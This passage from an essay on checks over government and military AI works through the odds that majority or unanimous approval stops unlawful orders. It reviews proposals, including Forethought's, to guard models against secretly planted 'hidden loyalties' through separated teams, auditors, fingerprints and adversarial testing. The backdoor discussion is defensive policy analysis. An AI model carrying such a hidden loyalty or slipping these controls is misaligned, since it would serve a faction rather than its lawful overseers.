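Suppose each of three interpreters independently errs 20 per cent of the time. Under majority rule, they approve an unlawful order 10.4 per cent of the time, either because exactly two err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 per cent) or because all three do (0.2³ = 0.8 per cent). If one interpreter is captured, the order passes whenever at least one of the other two errs, which happens 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8²). Under a unanimity rule, an unlawful order passes only if every honest interpreter wrongly approves it. But any one interpreter can also block a lawful order by mistake, so even with none captured, all three approve a lawful order only 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8³).

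Whether to require unanimous approval depends on the kind of order. Suppose an agency gives 1,000 orders and ten are unlawful. Requiring unanimity instead of a majority stops about one more unlawful order and blocks about 380 more lawful ones. That tradeoff would be very bad for benefit payments but could be good for sending soldiers to polling places, where lawful orders should be extremely rare. Unanimity would also let an opponent who gained control of one interpreter block every order, including an order to repel a real attack.

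If the president holds one of the three votes on his own order, he is in effect the captured interpreter in the table. Requiring unanimity still keeps the risk to 4 per cent if the other two judge independently, but they probably won't if he also appoints them and can dismiss them. The calculation assumes that interpreters make mistakes independently, and a shared appointing power makes their mistakes coincide. Suppose the three approvers follow the president's known wishes on a quarter of unlawful orders and judge the rest independently. They will then unanimously approve 25.6 per cent of unlawful orders (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.008), which is more than one honest interpreter would approve alone and far above the 0.8 per cent expected if all three judged every order independently.

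Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president has a strong claim to be able to dismiss an attorney general, a Judge Advocate General and an inspector general, so the three may not be separate checks. Interpreters can also share mistakes even if none of them has been captured, for instance if they all rely on the same false intelligence summary. Consulting three copies of the same AI model would add very little to consulting one, since they would tend to make the same errors. Forethought similarly warns that buying weapons from several suppliers doesn't help much if they all use one company's AI.

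Real independence would require approvers who owe their jobs to different people, which is hard to arrange under American law. *Bowsher* prevents Congress from giving an official it can remove a vote on executive decisions, and federal judges don't advise the president outside a real case. Congress might get around the limit on judges by adapting the procedure for search warrants, which judges grant in advance after hearing from the government alone. An AI could then move troops to a polling place only with the general's approval and a signed order from a judge who had also heard from an opposing lawyer. The president would no longer be the only person deciding whether there were armed enemies. He would probably object that this interferes with his command of the armed forces, and the courts might agree with him.

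### Who sets and checks the rules

Each option also depends on whoever writes it into the AI. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, a committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member must approve any change to the document that governs the AI's behaviour, and every member can read the logs of how the others use it. This would stop one member from changing the rules in secret, but the members come from the executive branch and the companies, and they could agree on a rule that suited them.

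Forethought proposes involving more people. Developers and governments would put the rules into contracts and laws as well as training documents. For military AI, several outside groups would see the full rules, including legislators from all the major parties, and the public would see a redacted version. Separate teams would write the rules, turn them into training data and train the model, so that one person couldn't easily add a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors with access to the training data would check for hidden loyalties. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would reveal later tampering.

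Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but expects some to survive because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is evidence against relying on that limit.

Forethought's firmest advice on ambiguous rules is to search for difficult cases before deployment, including absurd and controversial ones, and to test both the AI and its written rules against them. The polling-place order would be an obvious case to include. Testers could vary who the supposed enemies were, who vouched for them and who had appointed the approvers, then show the results to both parties before either knew which would hold the White House at the next election.
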